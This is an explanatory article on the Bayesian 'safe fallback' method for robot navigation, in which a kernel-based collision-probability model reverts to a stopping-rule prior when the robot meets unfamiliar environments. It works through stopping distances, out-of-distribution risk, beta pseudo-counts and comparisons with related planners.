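# Safe fallback to cautious behaviour when a learned planner meets unfamiliar environments

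## Why does a fast robot slow down where it cannot see?

In robot navigation, a safe fallback is a cautious behaviour that takes over when a learned planner is no longer trustworthy. A learned planner is a program that chooses a robot's motions using a model or policy fitted to data, such as records of which manoeuvres ended in a crash. It can drive a small car through a building it has never mapped faster than a planner built only on fixed safety rules can, but its predictions may be worthless in places unlike those where its data were collected. To combine speed with safety, Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, proposed building a safety rule into the probabilistic model itself, so that the rule takes over as relevant data run out. They started from the old driving problem that a moving vehicle needs room to stop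 but often has not yet seen whether that room is there.

### At the edge of the map

A robot in an unfamiliar building maps it while moving. Many robots carry a lidar, which sends out laser beams and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. Each reading marks some of the surroundings as free and some as occupied, and the rest stays unknown. The frontier is the boundary between space known to be free and unknown space, a definition that *SEAMLiS* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adopts from earlier work. In a long straight corridor, the frontier may be tens of metres ahead, but at a corner the wall hides what comes next, and the frontier may be a step or two from the robot's intended path.

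Most robots of this kind use receding-horizon planning, because the map changes with every reading and a detailed plan for the whole trip would be wasted effort. The planner works out a short stretch of motion, the robot starts on it, and the planner uses new readings to work out another stretch before the robot has finished the first. The MIT car that Richter and his co-authors drove, a radio-controlled model with a lidar, chose each stretch from a library of precomputed manoeuvres that reached 2 metres ahead.

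A short plan can be free of collisions from start to finish and still leave the robot unable to avoid one afterwards. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave that name to states from which the robot will hit something whatever it does next. The state includes the robot's speed as well as its position. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. No braking or steering can prevent the crash, though a vehicle parked in the same spot would be safe.

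So a planner has to look past the end of its own plan. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, argues that in general no fixed horizon is long enough, because a collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future when other things are moving. If everything else stands still, a horizon as long as the robot's stopping time is enough, because a robot at rest among fixed obstacles stays safe.

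Ideally, a planner would compute all the inevitable collision states, but LaValle reports that planners don't attempt this because the set is too complicated. The computation also needs a map of what lies beyond the frontier, which the robot doesn't have. At the same speed and angle, a car may be unable to avoid a crash if the corridor ends behind the corner, but safe if it continues.

The usual solution is a stricter rule that the robot can check: it must always be able to stop within space it has seen to be free. The baseline planner, which has no learned model, follows this rule. It treats every unknown cell of the map as a possible obstacle and accepts a manoeuvre only if an emergency stop from the end of that manoeuvre would stay inside observed free space. If the next round of planning finds no acceptable manoeuvre, the robot carries out the emergency stop it has already planned. The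 Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* similarly instructs British drivers to keep to a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, and to be ready for a blocked road beyond a blind bend.

The rule is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. A robot that cannot stop in time may still be able to swerve around a small obstacle, and the unseen space may be empty. A learned planner can gain speed only where the rule forbids a motion that would not have caused a collision.

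### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose a robot travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a. It needs a time v/a to come to rest. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

v/a × v/2 = v²/(2a).

The robot also keeps moving at full speed before it starts braking, because the sensor has to deliver a reading and the computer has to process it. If this takes t seconds, the reaction distance is vt and the total stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a).

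The table uses a braking rate of 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, and a delay of a tenth of a second. Both are illustrative round figures, not measurements from any of the robots discussed here.

| Speed (m/s) | Reaction distance (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
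| 20 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |

Doubling the speed from 4 to 8 m/s quadruples the braking distance. At 8 m/s the car would need more than three times the length of a 2-metre plan to stop, so a plan free of obstacles does not prove that the car is safe at that speed.

Turned around, the same formula gives a speed limit. If the robot can see d metres of clear space along its path, and the delay is small enough to ignore, the fastest speed from which it can still stop is

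v = √(2ad).

Including the delay lowers the limit slightly, to √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. Because of the square root, a robot has to see about four times as far to go twice as fast.

Safe speed therefore depends heavily on sensor range. According to *LOONG* (2026), a paper on fast drone flight, cameras typically detect obstacles at less than 5 metres. At the braking rate above, 5 metres of clear view allows about 7.1 m/s without the delay and 6.6 m/s with it. Lidar reaches much farther. In *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025), Ren and colleagues flew a small drone autonomously at over 20 m/s. HKU Bulletin's *With Flying Colours* gives the drone's lidar range as up to 70 metres and its replanning interval as a tenth of a second. Under the same assumptions, a 70-metre view would allow about 26 m/s, so 20 m/s is well below the limit in open air.

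Other work specifies the delay term in more detail. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) derives the top speed at which a drone can dodge a single pole, which depends on the sensing range, the time between camera frames and the processing time. For ground robots, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) relates the safe distance to the maximum braking force, the maximum acceleration and the length of one control cycle. Acceleration matters because a robot may be speeding up throughout the cycle in which an obstacle appears.

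A robot needs more distance to avoid a moving obstacle that is coming towards it. Fraichard shows that if an object approaches at speed u, the robot has to stop and then reverse until it matches that speed, which increases the distance it needs to (v + u)²/(2a). A robot travelling at 4 m/s needs about 3 metres for a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, compared with 1.6 metres for a stationary one. The simple stopping rule assumes a fixed map, as did Richter and his co-authors.

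The d in the formula is the clear distance in the direction of travel, so a sensor pointed elsewhere adds nothing to it. Kim and colleagues describe drones that turn their sensors towards the most informative part of a room while drifting sideways into a part they have not looked at. Such a drone may detect an obstacle too late to stop.

### The blind corner

A longer-range sensor helps in a forest clearing or a long corridor, but not at a corner, where a wall blocks the view. Richter and colleagues introduce their problem with this case. A car drives down a hallway towards a turn, and the baseline planner slows it from 4 m/s to 1 m/s because it otherwise can't find an emergency stop that both follows the turn and stays in observed space. On the table's figures, that cuts the stopping distance from 2 metres to 20 centimetres, which gives an idea of how little free space is available to the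 planner there.

The learned planner takes the turn at 6 m/s, even though every emergency stop available from its chosen manoeuvre would carry the car into space it has not seen. It goes ahead because its collision probability model gave a low probability for hallway turns like this one. The model is a learned function that estimates the chance that an action leads to an inevitable collision state.

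The delays caused by the stopping rule add up over a route. On a narrow, cluttered path through a laboratory, the baseline planner kept braking to about 1 m/s and took 23.7 seconds to reach the goal, while the learned planner rounded most corners at up to about 3 m/s and took 11.5 seconds. These times come from one reported run of each planner on one route, so the twofold difference may not be typical.

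Could a robot simply assume that unseen space is free? Richter, Ware and Roy (2014), in *High-Speed Autonomous Navigation of Unknown Environments using Learned Probabilities of Collision*, tried this in simulation, with 50 runs on each of four maps. The greedy planner, which headed for the goal at full speed, was quick when it arrived, but it arrived in only 12 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on the map. A conservative planner with a stopping rule succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent and took between 1.6 and 2.9 times as long. (It fell short of 100 per cent on two maps because the simulation required every planner to keep moving forward, which took away the option of standing still.)

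Experiments in the same paper raised the car's speed limit in steps from 1 to 5 m/s. At the low end, the conservative planner drove at the limit and beat the learned planner because it took a shorter path. As the limit rose, the conservative planner could not use the extra speed because it lacked information about the space ahead and had to keep its stopping distance short. A more powerful motor would not have helped.

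### Guessing from experience, and where the guesses stop being good

A learned model supplies a substitute for that information. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers collect examples that pair a description of a situation with what happened next, and a fitting procedure adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The function then gives an output for any situation, including ones that were not among the examples. This can work well in office buildings because they resemble each other. Their hallways tend to continue, and many of the turns are right angles.

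A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it is unlike the data the model was trained on, and in-distribution if it is similar. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. They also point out that the term has no generally agreed, precise definition. How different a situation must be to count as OOD depends on the model and on what the robot uses it for. A model can also do badly in a familiar building if it meets a rare situation that few of its training examples resembled.

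One might hope that a model's output would at least become hesitant far from its data. Often the reverse happens, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose that in a set of hallway runs, all at one speed, the robot had between 0 and 6 metres of clear space ahead, and crashes became rarer as that distance d grew. A common S-shaped curve for such data is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − 2)),

where p is the probability of a crash. It gives 50 per cent at 2 metres and just under 2 per cent at 6 metres, and say that both agree with the records. Now the robot enters a wood and measures 12 metres of open space between two trees. The curve gives a crash probability of about 1 in 22,000. No example anywhere near 12 metres supports that number, and no example came from a wood. It is just where the curve goes when someone extends it, and the farther out the query, the closer to certainty the output gets.

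Neural networks are prone to the same fault. Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks often assign a high probability to a wrong answer on OOD data. Richter and colleagues write that the predictions of learned models in general "may be arbitrarily bad" outside the domain of the training data. A fast robot loses some seconds when its model overstates the risk, but it can be destroyed or injure someone behind the corner when the model understates it.

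Bayesian statistics offers a more disciplined way to handle limited data. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, the assumptions made before any data is collected, and combines it with observations to produce a posterior. For example, suppose a robot is in a building that is either tidy, where 1 corner in 10 is blocked, or cluttered, where 5 in 10 are. If the prior gives each kind an even chance, the first corner has a 30 per cent chance of being blocked. The robot then passes three clear corners. The probability of this is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 in a tidy building and 0.5³ ≈ 0.13 in a cluttered one, so the posterior probability that the building is tidy rises to about 85 per cent, and the chance that the next corner is blocked falls to about 16 per cent.

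After ten clear corners that chance levels off close to 10 per cent, because almost no doubt remains about which kind of building this is. Doubt of that sort is called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. The remaining 1 in 10 is a fact about tidy buildings that further driving will not change. The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. A planner can weigh a well-documented 10 per cent risk against the time saved by taking it, but a 10 per cent figure with no data behind it is hardly a measurement of risk.

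When the model has no relevant data, its posterior equals its prior, which the designer chooses. Richter and colleagues put the stopping rule in that prior.

Combining the stopping rule with the learned model makes sense because each has a drawback. The stopping rule is slow everywhere, braking the car as hard at the thousandth ordinary hallway corner as at the first. The learned model is fast but reliable only where it has data, and the number it returns in an unfamiliar place can look just like one from a familiar place.

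## How can a planner learn the risk of driving beyond its map?

A planner could calculate the risk of taking a blind corner at speed if it had the probability of each possible layout behind the corner. In their 2015 paper, Richter and colleagues described this ideal planner and explained why nobody can build it. They replaced the missing probabilities with a single number that a model can learn to predict from simulated driving.

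### The ideal planner

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical model for decisions with incomplete information. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the sensors then detect, and the penalty for each action. For the MIT car, a state consists of the car's configuration (position, heading, steering curvature and speed) and a map that marks each cell of a grid as free or occupied. The planner has the exact configuration but only the part of the map that the sensors have observed. The penalty for an action is its duration in seconds, plus an extra penalty J_c if it causes a collision.

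Because part of the map is hidden, the planner needs a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible map. Each laser scan changes the belief through the same Bayesian updating used earlier to tell a tidy building from a cluttered one. The best action has the lowest expected cost over all the maps the belief still allows and everything the car might later see and do.

There are too many possible maps for an exact calculation. A floor 50 metres square, divided into 10-centimetre cells, has 250,000 cells and therefore 2^250,000 possible maps, a number with more than 75,000 digits. Approximate methods can sometimes handle huge problems, but they still need a starting belief about which maps are likely, and Richter and colleagues argue that nobody has an accurate one for real-world places. It would have to reflect that occupied cells line up into walls and that walls run parallel to form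 hallways, as well as all the other regularities of buildings and forests.

The fallback option is to treat every map as equally likely, which gives each cell an independent 50% chance of being occupied. A scan then gives no information about the cells it did not reach. A strip of unseen floor 1 metre long and 30 centimetres wide contains 30 cells, so under this belief it has about a one in a billion chance of being clear, even in the middle of a straight hallway. A planner with this belief would be at least as cautious as the baseline planner.

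Other researchers have tried to predict the unseen map directly. In *High-Speed Robot Navigation using Predicted Occupancy Maps*, Katyal, Polevoy and colleagues (2020) limited a small car's depth camera to a range of 3 metres and trained a neural network to fill in the map beyond it. Without predictions, the car reached its goal in all five runs at a top speed of 3 m/s, but in only one of five at 4 m/s. With predictions, it succeeded in three of five runs at 4 m/s, and in four of five after the network received further training on data from the same place. Five runs are too few to measure the improvement well, and one failure in five is a high rate for a fast vehicle.

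A single filled-in map also leaves out other plausible maps. Quilter, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments*, used a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to draw ten plausible local maps and plan across all of them. Their simulated agent reached the goal in 47.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 20.4 per cent when a network supplied one best guess. But the agent moved in half-metre steps through synthetic grid worlds and had no range sensor, so the result is weak evidence about a car with a lidar. Quilter and colleagues also list the computing time per planning step among the things to improve.

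### Three costs in one rule

Richter and colleagues avoided the map distribution by asking what the planner would use it for. In a POMDP, the cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows. They split the second part into time and collisions:

future cost from a state = remaining time + J_c × ICS,

where ICS is 1 if the state is an inevitable collision state and 0 otherwise. The split requires some simplifying assumptions. The car avoids a collision whenever it still can, so crashes follow only from inevitable collision states, and after a crash it recovers and drives on to the goal.

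The planner doesn't know which state it will be in after the action, because it doesn't know the map, so it has to average over the possibilities. The average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The collision part therefore becomes J_c times the probability that the action ends in an inevitable collision state, and the planner picks the action that minimises

action time + estimated time to goal + J_c × collision probability.

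To illustrate the rule, suppose a car approaches a corner at 4 m/s and can hug the inside wall or swing wide. Each manoeuvre is 2 metres long and takes half a second, but the wide one leaves 11 metres to the goal instead of 10.

| | Hug the inside | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Action time | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Estimated time to goal | 2.5 s | 2.75 s |
| Collision probability | 10% | 2% |
| Total if J_c = 10 s | 4.0 s | 3.45 s |
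| Total if J_c = 2 s | 3.2 s | 3.29 s |

The car swings wide when the collision penalty J_c is 10 seconds and cuts the corner when it is 2 seconds. J_c sets how much collision risk the planner will accept to save time. At 10 seconds, it will accept one extra percentage point of collision probability to save a tenth of a second. Richter and colleagues used small penalties so that the car would drive aggressively. They contrast this choice with aircraft collision avoidance, where designers set the penalty so high that the system puts avoiding collisions ahead of nearly everything else.

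The action time is the duration of the manoeuvre, which is correct if the car doesn't hit anything during it. The planner checks the manoeuvre against the obstacles it has observed, and at a range of 2 metres the lidar has nearly always detected whatever is there.

The estimated time to goal comes from a shortest-path search on the grid. The search treats unknown cells as free, ignores the car's limits on steering and braking, and assumes that the car keeps its current speed. The estimate is therefore usually too low, and it can lead the car towards an apparent shortcut that is blocked by a wall.

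Only the collision probability then accounts for danger in unseen space. If it is wrongly close to zero for every action, the rule minimises time as if unknown space were free. The greedy planner did much the same in the 2014 simulations and crashed in most of its runs.

### Labelling the risk

To predict the collision probability, Richter and colleagues reduced each combination of partial map and action to four numbers, called features:

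- the smallest distance to a known obstacle along the action;
- the average distance to an obstacle or the frontier within a 60-degree cone ahead, taken over several points along the action;
- the length of straight free path directly ahead, also averaged over several points;
- the car's speed at the end of the action.

This step reduces a grid of thousands of cells to four numerical features, which makes the learning problem manageable. It also assumes that these features capture everything relevant to the risk, so two corners with the same features must be equally dangerous, even in different buildings. If data from two places show different risks for the same features, Richter and colleagues conclude that the features are not rich enough. They chose the features by hand and list the difficulty of doing so among the main limitations of their work.

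The collision probability model also needs examples with known outcomes. Crashing a real car thousands of times would be slow and expensive, so they generated the examples in simulation:

1. The simulator places the car at a random position, heading, steering curvature and speed in a training map.
2. It computes the laser scan that the car would receive there. This one scan becomes the car's partial map, and the rest of the training map stays hidden.
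3. It picks a random manoeuvre that hits none of the obstacles in the partial map.
4. A separate training planner starts from the end of that manoeuvre and searches the complete training map for a way to continue for three more manoeuvres, or 6 metres, without hitting anything.
5. If it finds one, the example gets the label "non-collision". If every sequence hits something, the label is "collision".
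6. The program calculates the four features from the partial map and the manoeuvre, and stores them with the label.

The features contain only what the car could have observed, but the label depends on its actual surroundings, including what it couldn't see. From many examples, the model can learn how the visible part of a hallway relates to the danger in the hidden part, without representing the hidden part as a map. In one example, the car enters a hairpin turn on the inside at about 8 m/s, and every continuation ends at a wall because the car can't steer sharply enough. In another, the hallway continues straight and the training planner quickly finds a way through.

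Step 2 simplifies the problem by using a single scan, whereas a real car builds its map from many. Simulating a realistic history for each example would take longer and would require a planner to produce that history. The 6-metre search is also a compromise. If the search is too short, it ends before some inevitable crashes happen, and the states that lead to them are wrongly labelled "non-collision". Richter and colleagues got comparable results with other lengths, and they report that inevitable collisions nearly always happened within 6 metres. At the illustrative braking rate used earlier, however, a car at its top speed of 8 m/s needs 6.4 metres to stop, which is slightly longer than the search.

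The labels are also optimistic because the training planner knows the whole map. A "non-collision" label means that an escape exists, but the real car has to find that escape while moving and may see it too late.

*FutureRay* (2026) also predicts quantities that the planner can use directly, instead of a full map. It forecasts how much clear range a four-legged robot will have in each forward direction, along with the robot's short-term risk of an encounter. A planner then sets the speed using a model of reaction and braking distance. Training penalizes overestimates of the range more than underestimates, which makes the forecast somewhat cautious.

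### The first version

Richter, Ware and Roy had tried a simpler form of the idea in 2014. Their planner estimated the chance p of entering an inevitable collision state at each time step along a trajectory, and combined the steps with the formula

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

A constant risk of 2 per cent per step compounds to 18 per cent over ten steps, so the planner has to compare trajectories of equal duration or correct for differences in length.

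The 2014 model used five features: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the distance to the frontier, the car's velocity towards each of them, and its overall speed. Its labels came from simulated drives in which a car started at a random point and headed greedily for the goal. If the car arrived, every situation along the way counted as "non-collision", and if it crashed, the situations leading up to the crash counted as "collision". These labels measure how dangerous a situation is for a greedy driver, whereas the 2015 labels measure whether any driver could still escape.

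In about 15 minutes, 250 such runs on one map produced 5,125 data points. Richter and colleagues fitted them with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Fitting took 0.03 seconds. The fitted model predicted a high risk for driving fast near the frontier and a much lower risk for slowing down or keeping away from it.

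The 50-run simulations described earlier compared the learned planner with the greedy and conservative planners on four maps. The model had trained on only one of those maps. The times are averages.

| Map | Greedy | Conservative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | 7.1 s, 20% arrived | 14.9 s, 100% arrived | 9.1 s, 100% arrived |
| Test map 1 | 6.5 s, 32% | 18.6 s, 96% | 13.7 s, 94% |
| Test map 2 | 3.3 s, 46% | 8.4 s, 100% | 6.8 s, 100% |
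| Test map 3 | 6.1 s, 12% | 10.0 s, 92% | 7.9 s, 100% |

The learned planner took 39 per cent less time than the conservative one on the training map, and 19 to 26 per cent less on the test maps. The shapes of the maps may explain some of the difference in savings, but the test maps are the better guide to how much time the learned planner would save in a new building.

The two planners' success rates are close. The difference between 96 and 94 per cent on test map 1 is a single run, and over all three test maps the learned planner failed 3 times in 150 runs and the conservative planner 6 times. But small samples can leave a fair amount of risk undetected, since even 50 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of almost 6 per cent.

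The learned planner was faster even though it drove 13 to 32 per cent farther. The conservative planner cut the inside of every curve, while the learned planner swung wide around blind corners without being programmed to. Swinging wide keeps the car away from the frontier, which the model had linked to crashes. It also lets the lidar reach farther around the corner and leaves more room to turn. The learned planner slowed down near the frontier and sped up where it could see a long way.

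Some of what the model learned was specific to the vehicle. Richter and colleagues repeated the training with four simulated cars that differed in how sharply they could steer, accelerate and brake, and got clearly different weights for each. The model therefore has to be retrained for a new car, even in the same building.

They also put the model trained in simulation on a one-eighth-scale radio-controlled car. It drove through 60 metres of unmapped laboratory space at up to about 4 m/s, and the goal came into view only near the end. The test showed that the method could run on real hardware with a real lidar, but they gave no success rate and did not run the conservative planner on the same course.

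### Taking risks or getting a better view?

If the learned planner does better partly because swinging wide lets it see farther around corners, a planner that never risks driving into unseen space might get the same advantage by swinging wide too.

*Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) describes a planner that guesses what lies beyond its map. In the paper's tests, it assumed that unseen space was free apart from short extensions of the visible walls. The planner uses its guess to predict what the robot would see after each possible move, and so which moves will allow higher speeds later. It only makes moves from which the robot could stop within observed space, so a wrong guess can delay the robot but cannot cause a crash. The simulated car also took wide turns at corners.

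They compared their planner with the 2015 learned planner, which they had trained on 50,000 sample maps, in random simulated hallways 1.2 metres wide. To match their planner's average travel time, the learned planner would have had to accept a collision probability of roughly 5 per cent. When they raised the learned planner's collision penalty to make it safer, it became much slower than theirs.

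This result seriously challenges the claim that speed requires risk. The 2015 baseline planner obeys the stopping rule but doesn't plan for a better view, so comparing against it overstates how much the car gains by breaking the rule. But the result has limits, because Janson and colleagues assumed perfect sensing and motion and simulated a car that brakes at only 1 m/s². Their planner also needed about half a second per decision in a maze and 1.3 seconds in an office building. At 4 m/s, a car covers 2 metres in half a second, which is the length of one of the MIT car's manoeuvres.

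Elhafsi, Ivanovic and colleagues (2019), in *Map-Predictive Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, took a similar approach in simulation, using a neural network to predict unseen cells. They object that the 2015 planner lacks formal safety guarantees. That planner was designed to use an estimated probability instead. Richter's later doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), describes a second model that predicts how useful future measurements will be, and reports faster navigation even with conventional safety constraints in place.

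### No record of the data

A more basic weakness of the 2014 planner is that it can't determine whether its training data included thousands of situations like the present one or none. Logistic regression compresses the 5,125 data points into six numbers, one weight for each feature and a constant, and the planner then uses only those numbers.

The curve's shape makes this worse because its output gets closer to certainty the farther a situation lies from the data, as in the earlier example of the wood. If the predicted risk falls towards zero, the collision term in the planner's rule almost vanishes, and the planner drives much like the greedy one.

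More training of the same kind would not fix this. In the 2014 experiments, the weights stabilised as simulated runs accumulated, so the runs were enough to fit the curve for hallways like those in the training map. A thousand more runs there would make the weights more precise but provide no evidence about a forest. For the 2015 planner, Richter and colleagues therefore replaced the curve with a model that keeps its examples and measures how many are close to the current situation.

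## How does a safety rule become a prior that takes over in unfamiliar places?

The collision probability model in the 2015 planner counts how often situations like the present one led to a crash in training, and adds a few imaginary situations whose outcomes come from the stopping rule. These imaginary situations hardly affect the result when the car has plenty of relevant examples, but they determine it when the car has none.

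### Imaginary crashes

Suppose first that a car takes exactly the same corner in exactly the same way many times, and that each attempt ends in a crash with a fixed but unknown probability θ. Each attempt is a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes. A Bayesian model of θ needs a prior over the numbers between 0 and 1, and the usual choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

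θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The numbers α and β set its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β).

If the car makes n attempts and crashes in s of them, the probability of that record is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n−s). Multiplying this by the prior just adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with α + s in place of α and β + n − s in place of β. A prior that keeps its form in this way is called conjugate, as course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. The chance that the next attempt ends in a crash is the mean of the posterior:

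(α + s) / (α + β + n).

The formula treats α as extra crashes and β as extra escapes, which is why statisticians call them pseudo-counts. They need not be whole numbers. With α = 3 and β = 2, the initial risk estimate is 60 per cent, as if three of five earlier attempts had ended in a crash. Ten real attempts without a crash lower the estimate to 3/15, or 20 per cent, and a total of 95 lower it to 3 per cent.

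*Posterior mean* (Cook, 2026) describes the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the average of the data, with α + β as the effective sample size of the prior. If α + β is 5, the prior counts as five imaginary attempts, which have a third of the weight after ten real attempts and a twentieth after 95.

### From the same corner to similar corners

The four features that describe a manoeuvre vary continuously, so even in a set of 50,000 training examples, a count of exact matches to the present situation would nearly always be zero. One remedy is to weight each example by how closely it resembles the present situation. A kernel is a function that assigns this weight, from 1 for an identical situation down to 0 for an unrelated one.

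Statisticians have averaged data with kernels since the 1960s, but most of their methods returned a single best estimate and could not include a prior. Vega-Brown, Doniec and Roy (2014) derived a Bayesian version in *Nonparametric Bayesian inference on multivariate exponential families*. Their model covers many kinds of data, but the crash case is enough to follow the argument.

Each training situation x_i has its own unknown crash probability θ_i and a recorded outcome y_i, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The planner must estimate θ*, the crash probability in the present situation x*. A full Bayesian treatment would need a joint prior describing how all these probabilities vary together. With 50,000 training examples, that prior would cover 50,001 unknowns.

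Vega-Brown and his co-authors assume that the training probabilities are independent of one another once θ* is known. Even if two training corners are nearly identical, the model uses each only as evidence about the present corner, not about the other. The posterior for θ* is then the prior multiplied by one factor for each example.

Each factor is the probability of outcome y_i in situation x_i, calculated from θ*. If x_i and x* are identical, this is the ordinary Bernoulli probability f(y), which is θ* for a crash and 1 − θ* for an escape. If they differ, some other distribution g applies, and the model needs a limit on how different g can be. Vega-Brown and colleagues set the limit with the information divergence, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

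D(g‖f) = Σ g(y) log(g(y)/f(y)) ≤ ρ(x*, x_i).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The bound ρ is zero for identical situations and might, for example, increase in proportion to the distance between them. It limits the information lost by treating an observation from one situation as if it came from the other.

Many distributions g satisfy the bound. The model uses the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the bound itself. The paper's main theorem states that this distribution has the form

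g(y) ∝ f(y)^k,

where k is a kernel value between 0 and 1 that depends on x* and x_i.

A short calculation shows where the power comes from. To maximise the entropy −Σ g log g while holding the divergence at ρ, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ and sets the derivative to zero. The result is

(1 + λ) log g = λ log f + constant,

so g is proportional to f raised to the power λ/(1 + λ). A tight bound makes λ large and brings the exponent close to 1, so the example counts almost in full. A loose bound brings the exponent to 0, at which point g is an even split between crash and escape and the example provides no information.

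A crash with kernel weight k_i therefore multiplies the posterior by θ^(k_i) instead of θ, and an escape multiplies it by (1 − θ)^(k_i). The exponents add up as before, and the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters α + Σ k_i y_i and β + Σ k_i(1 − y_i). Its mean is the formula that Richter and colleagues put into their planner:

f_c = (α + Σ k_i y_i) / (α + β + Σ k_i).

A training crash with a weight of 0.3 counts as three tenths of a crash.

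Vega-Brown and colleagues call this inference exact, but that claim needs qualifying when the outcomes are yes or no. The theorem's factor for a crash, normalised as a probability, is θ^k / (θ^k + (1 − θ)^k). The closed-form posterior omits the denominator, which depends on θ and varies between 1 and 1.41 at k = 0.5. The theorem therefore motivates the counting formula for crashes but does not strictly imply it.

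Medical statisticians use the same algebra to borrow data from old trials. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes a method that raises the likelihood of the old data to a fixed power between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means multiplying the old counts by that power and adding them to the prior's pseudo-counts. The statistician chooses one discount for a whole trial, whereas the kernel discounts each example separately.

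### What the shortcut gives up and gains

The kernel model's assumptions about the training examples change with the situation the planner queries. It is therefore not a full generative model, which would give one consistent description of how all the data arose. When the planner compares two manoeuvres, the two predictions need not be consistent with any single joint distribution.

In a review published online by NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer made the related point that the model's predictions for several targets are independent, whereas those of a Gaussian process are correlated. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model of an entire unknown function, in which learning the value at one point also changes the estimates nearby. Losing these correlations matters little for the car's planner, because its rule uses only the average risk of each action, which correlations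 between actions don't affect. They would matter to a planner that had to calculate the chance of surviving a series of risky corners.

The kernel model also cannot continue a trend. Vega-Brown and colleagues warn that it will perform poorly where data are sparse and will likely fail to forecast a time series. This would be a serious fault in most prediction tasks, but it suits a safety fallback. Where the model has no examples, it returns to its prior instead of extending a curve as the 2014 planner did, so its behaviour there depends on the prior the designer wrote.

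The main gain is speed. Vega-Brown and colleagues report that, with N examples, a prediction can take time proportional to log N and memory proportional to N. On a standard set of motorcycle crash-test measurements, their model trained in 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.52 seconds for an ordinary Gaussian process, with almost the same error. On synthetic data, it trained in 0.022 seconds, compared with 7.08 seconds for a more elaborate Gaussian-process model, and recovered the true distribution more closely. Vega-Brown and colleagues treat these times as only a rough guide, and both tasks involved predicting continuous quantities, not crashes.

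Richter and colleagues considered a Gaussian process for their collision model but rejected it because classification would "likely be too slow to run online". A Gaussian process classifier passes a Gaussian quantity through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The product of a Gaussian prior and such a curve is not Gaussian, so the posterior has no simple formula and the computer has to approximate it. The standard method also uses a matrix with a row and a column for each example, which means 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 examples, although approximations with smaller matrices exist. Richter and colleagues reported no timing comparison, so their reason was a judgement about the methods and computers of 2015.

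*ContraMap* (2026), a paper on robot mapping, notes that Bayesian classification with kernel features and an S-shaped curve still requires repeatedly inverting a matrix, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of features.

The counting formula is still used for mapping. *Multitask Learning for Scalable and Dense Multilayer Bayesian Map Inference* (2021) applies the same beta update to estimate whether a robot can drive over a patch of ground. *Convolutional Bayesian Kernel Inference for 3D Semantic Mapping* (2022) lists the formula's practical drawbacks: an engineer has to design and tune the kernel by hand, and searching for nearby examples slows each update.

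### The stopping rule in five pseudo-counts

The effective data count, N_eff, is the sum of the kernel weights, Σ k_i. It counts the training examples near the present situation, weighting each by its similarity. The prior's strength is N_pr = α + β. In each prediction, the data have a weight of N_eff/(N_eff + N_pr) and the prior has the rest.

Richter and colleagues set N_pr to 5. With 50,000 training examples, they found that N_eff was typically 100 or more when the test environment resembled the training map, and far below 1 when it was fundamentally different, such as a forest after training in an office building. The prior's share is therefore at most about 5 per cent in the familiar environment and close to 100 per cent in the unfamiliar one.

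The formula allows α and β to vary between situations, so they can encode the stopping rule. For each action, the planner compares the free distance ahead with the distance the car needs to stop. If the car has room to stop, α and the prior collision probability are both zero. Otherwise, both are positive. Richter and colleagues don't specify how large the probability should be, so the designer has to decide how to split the five pseudo-counts between α and β, and whether the split depends on how badly an action breaks the rule.

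The car uses the same control rule everywhere, without switching planners. As N_eff falls, the collision term depends less on recorded crashes and more on stopping distance. Richter and colleagues conclude that, if the collision penalty J_c is large enough, the planner then behaves essentially like the baseline planner.

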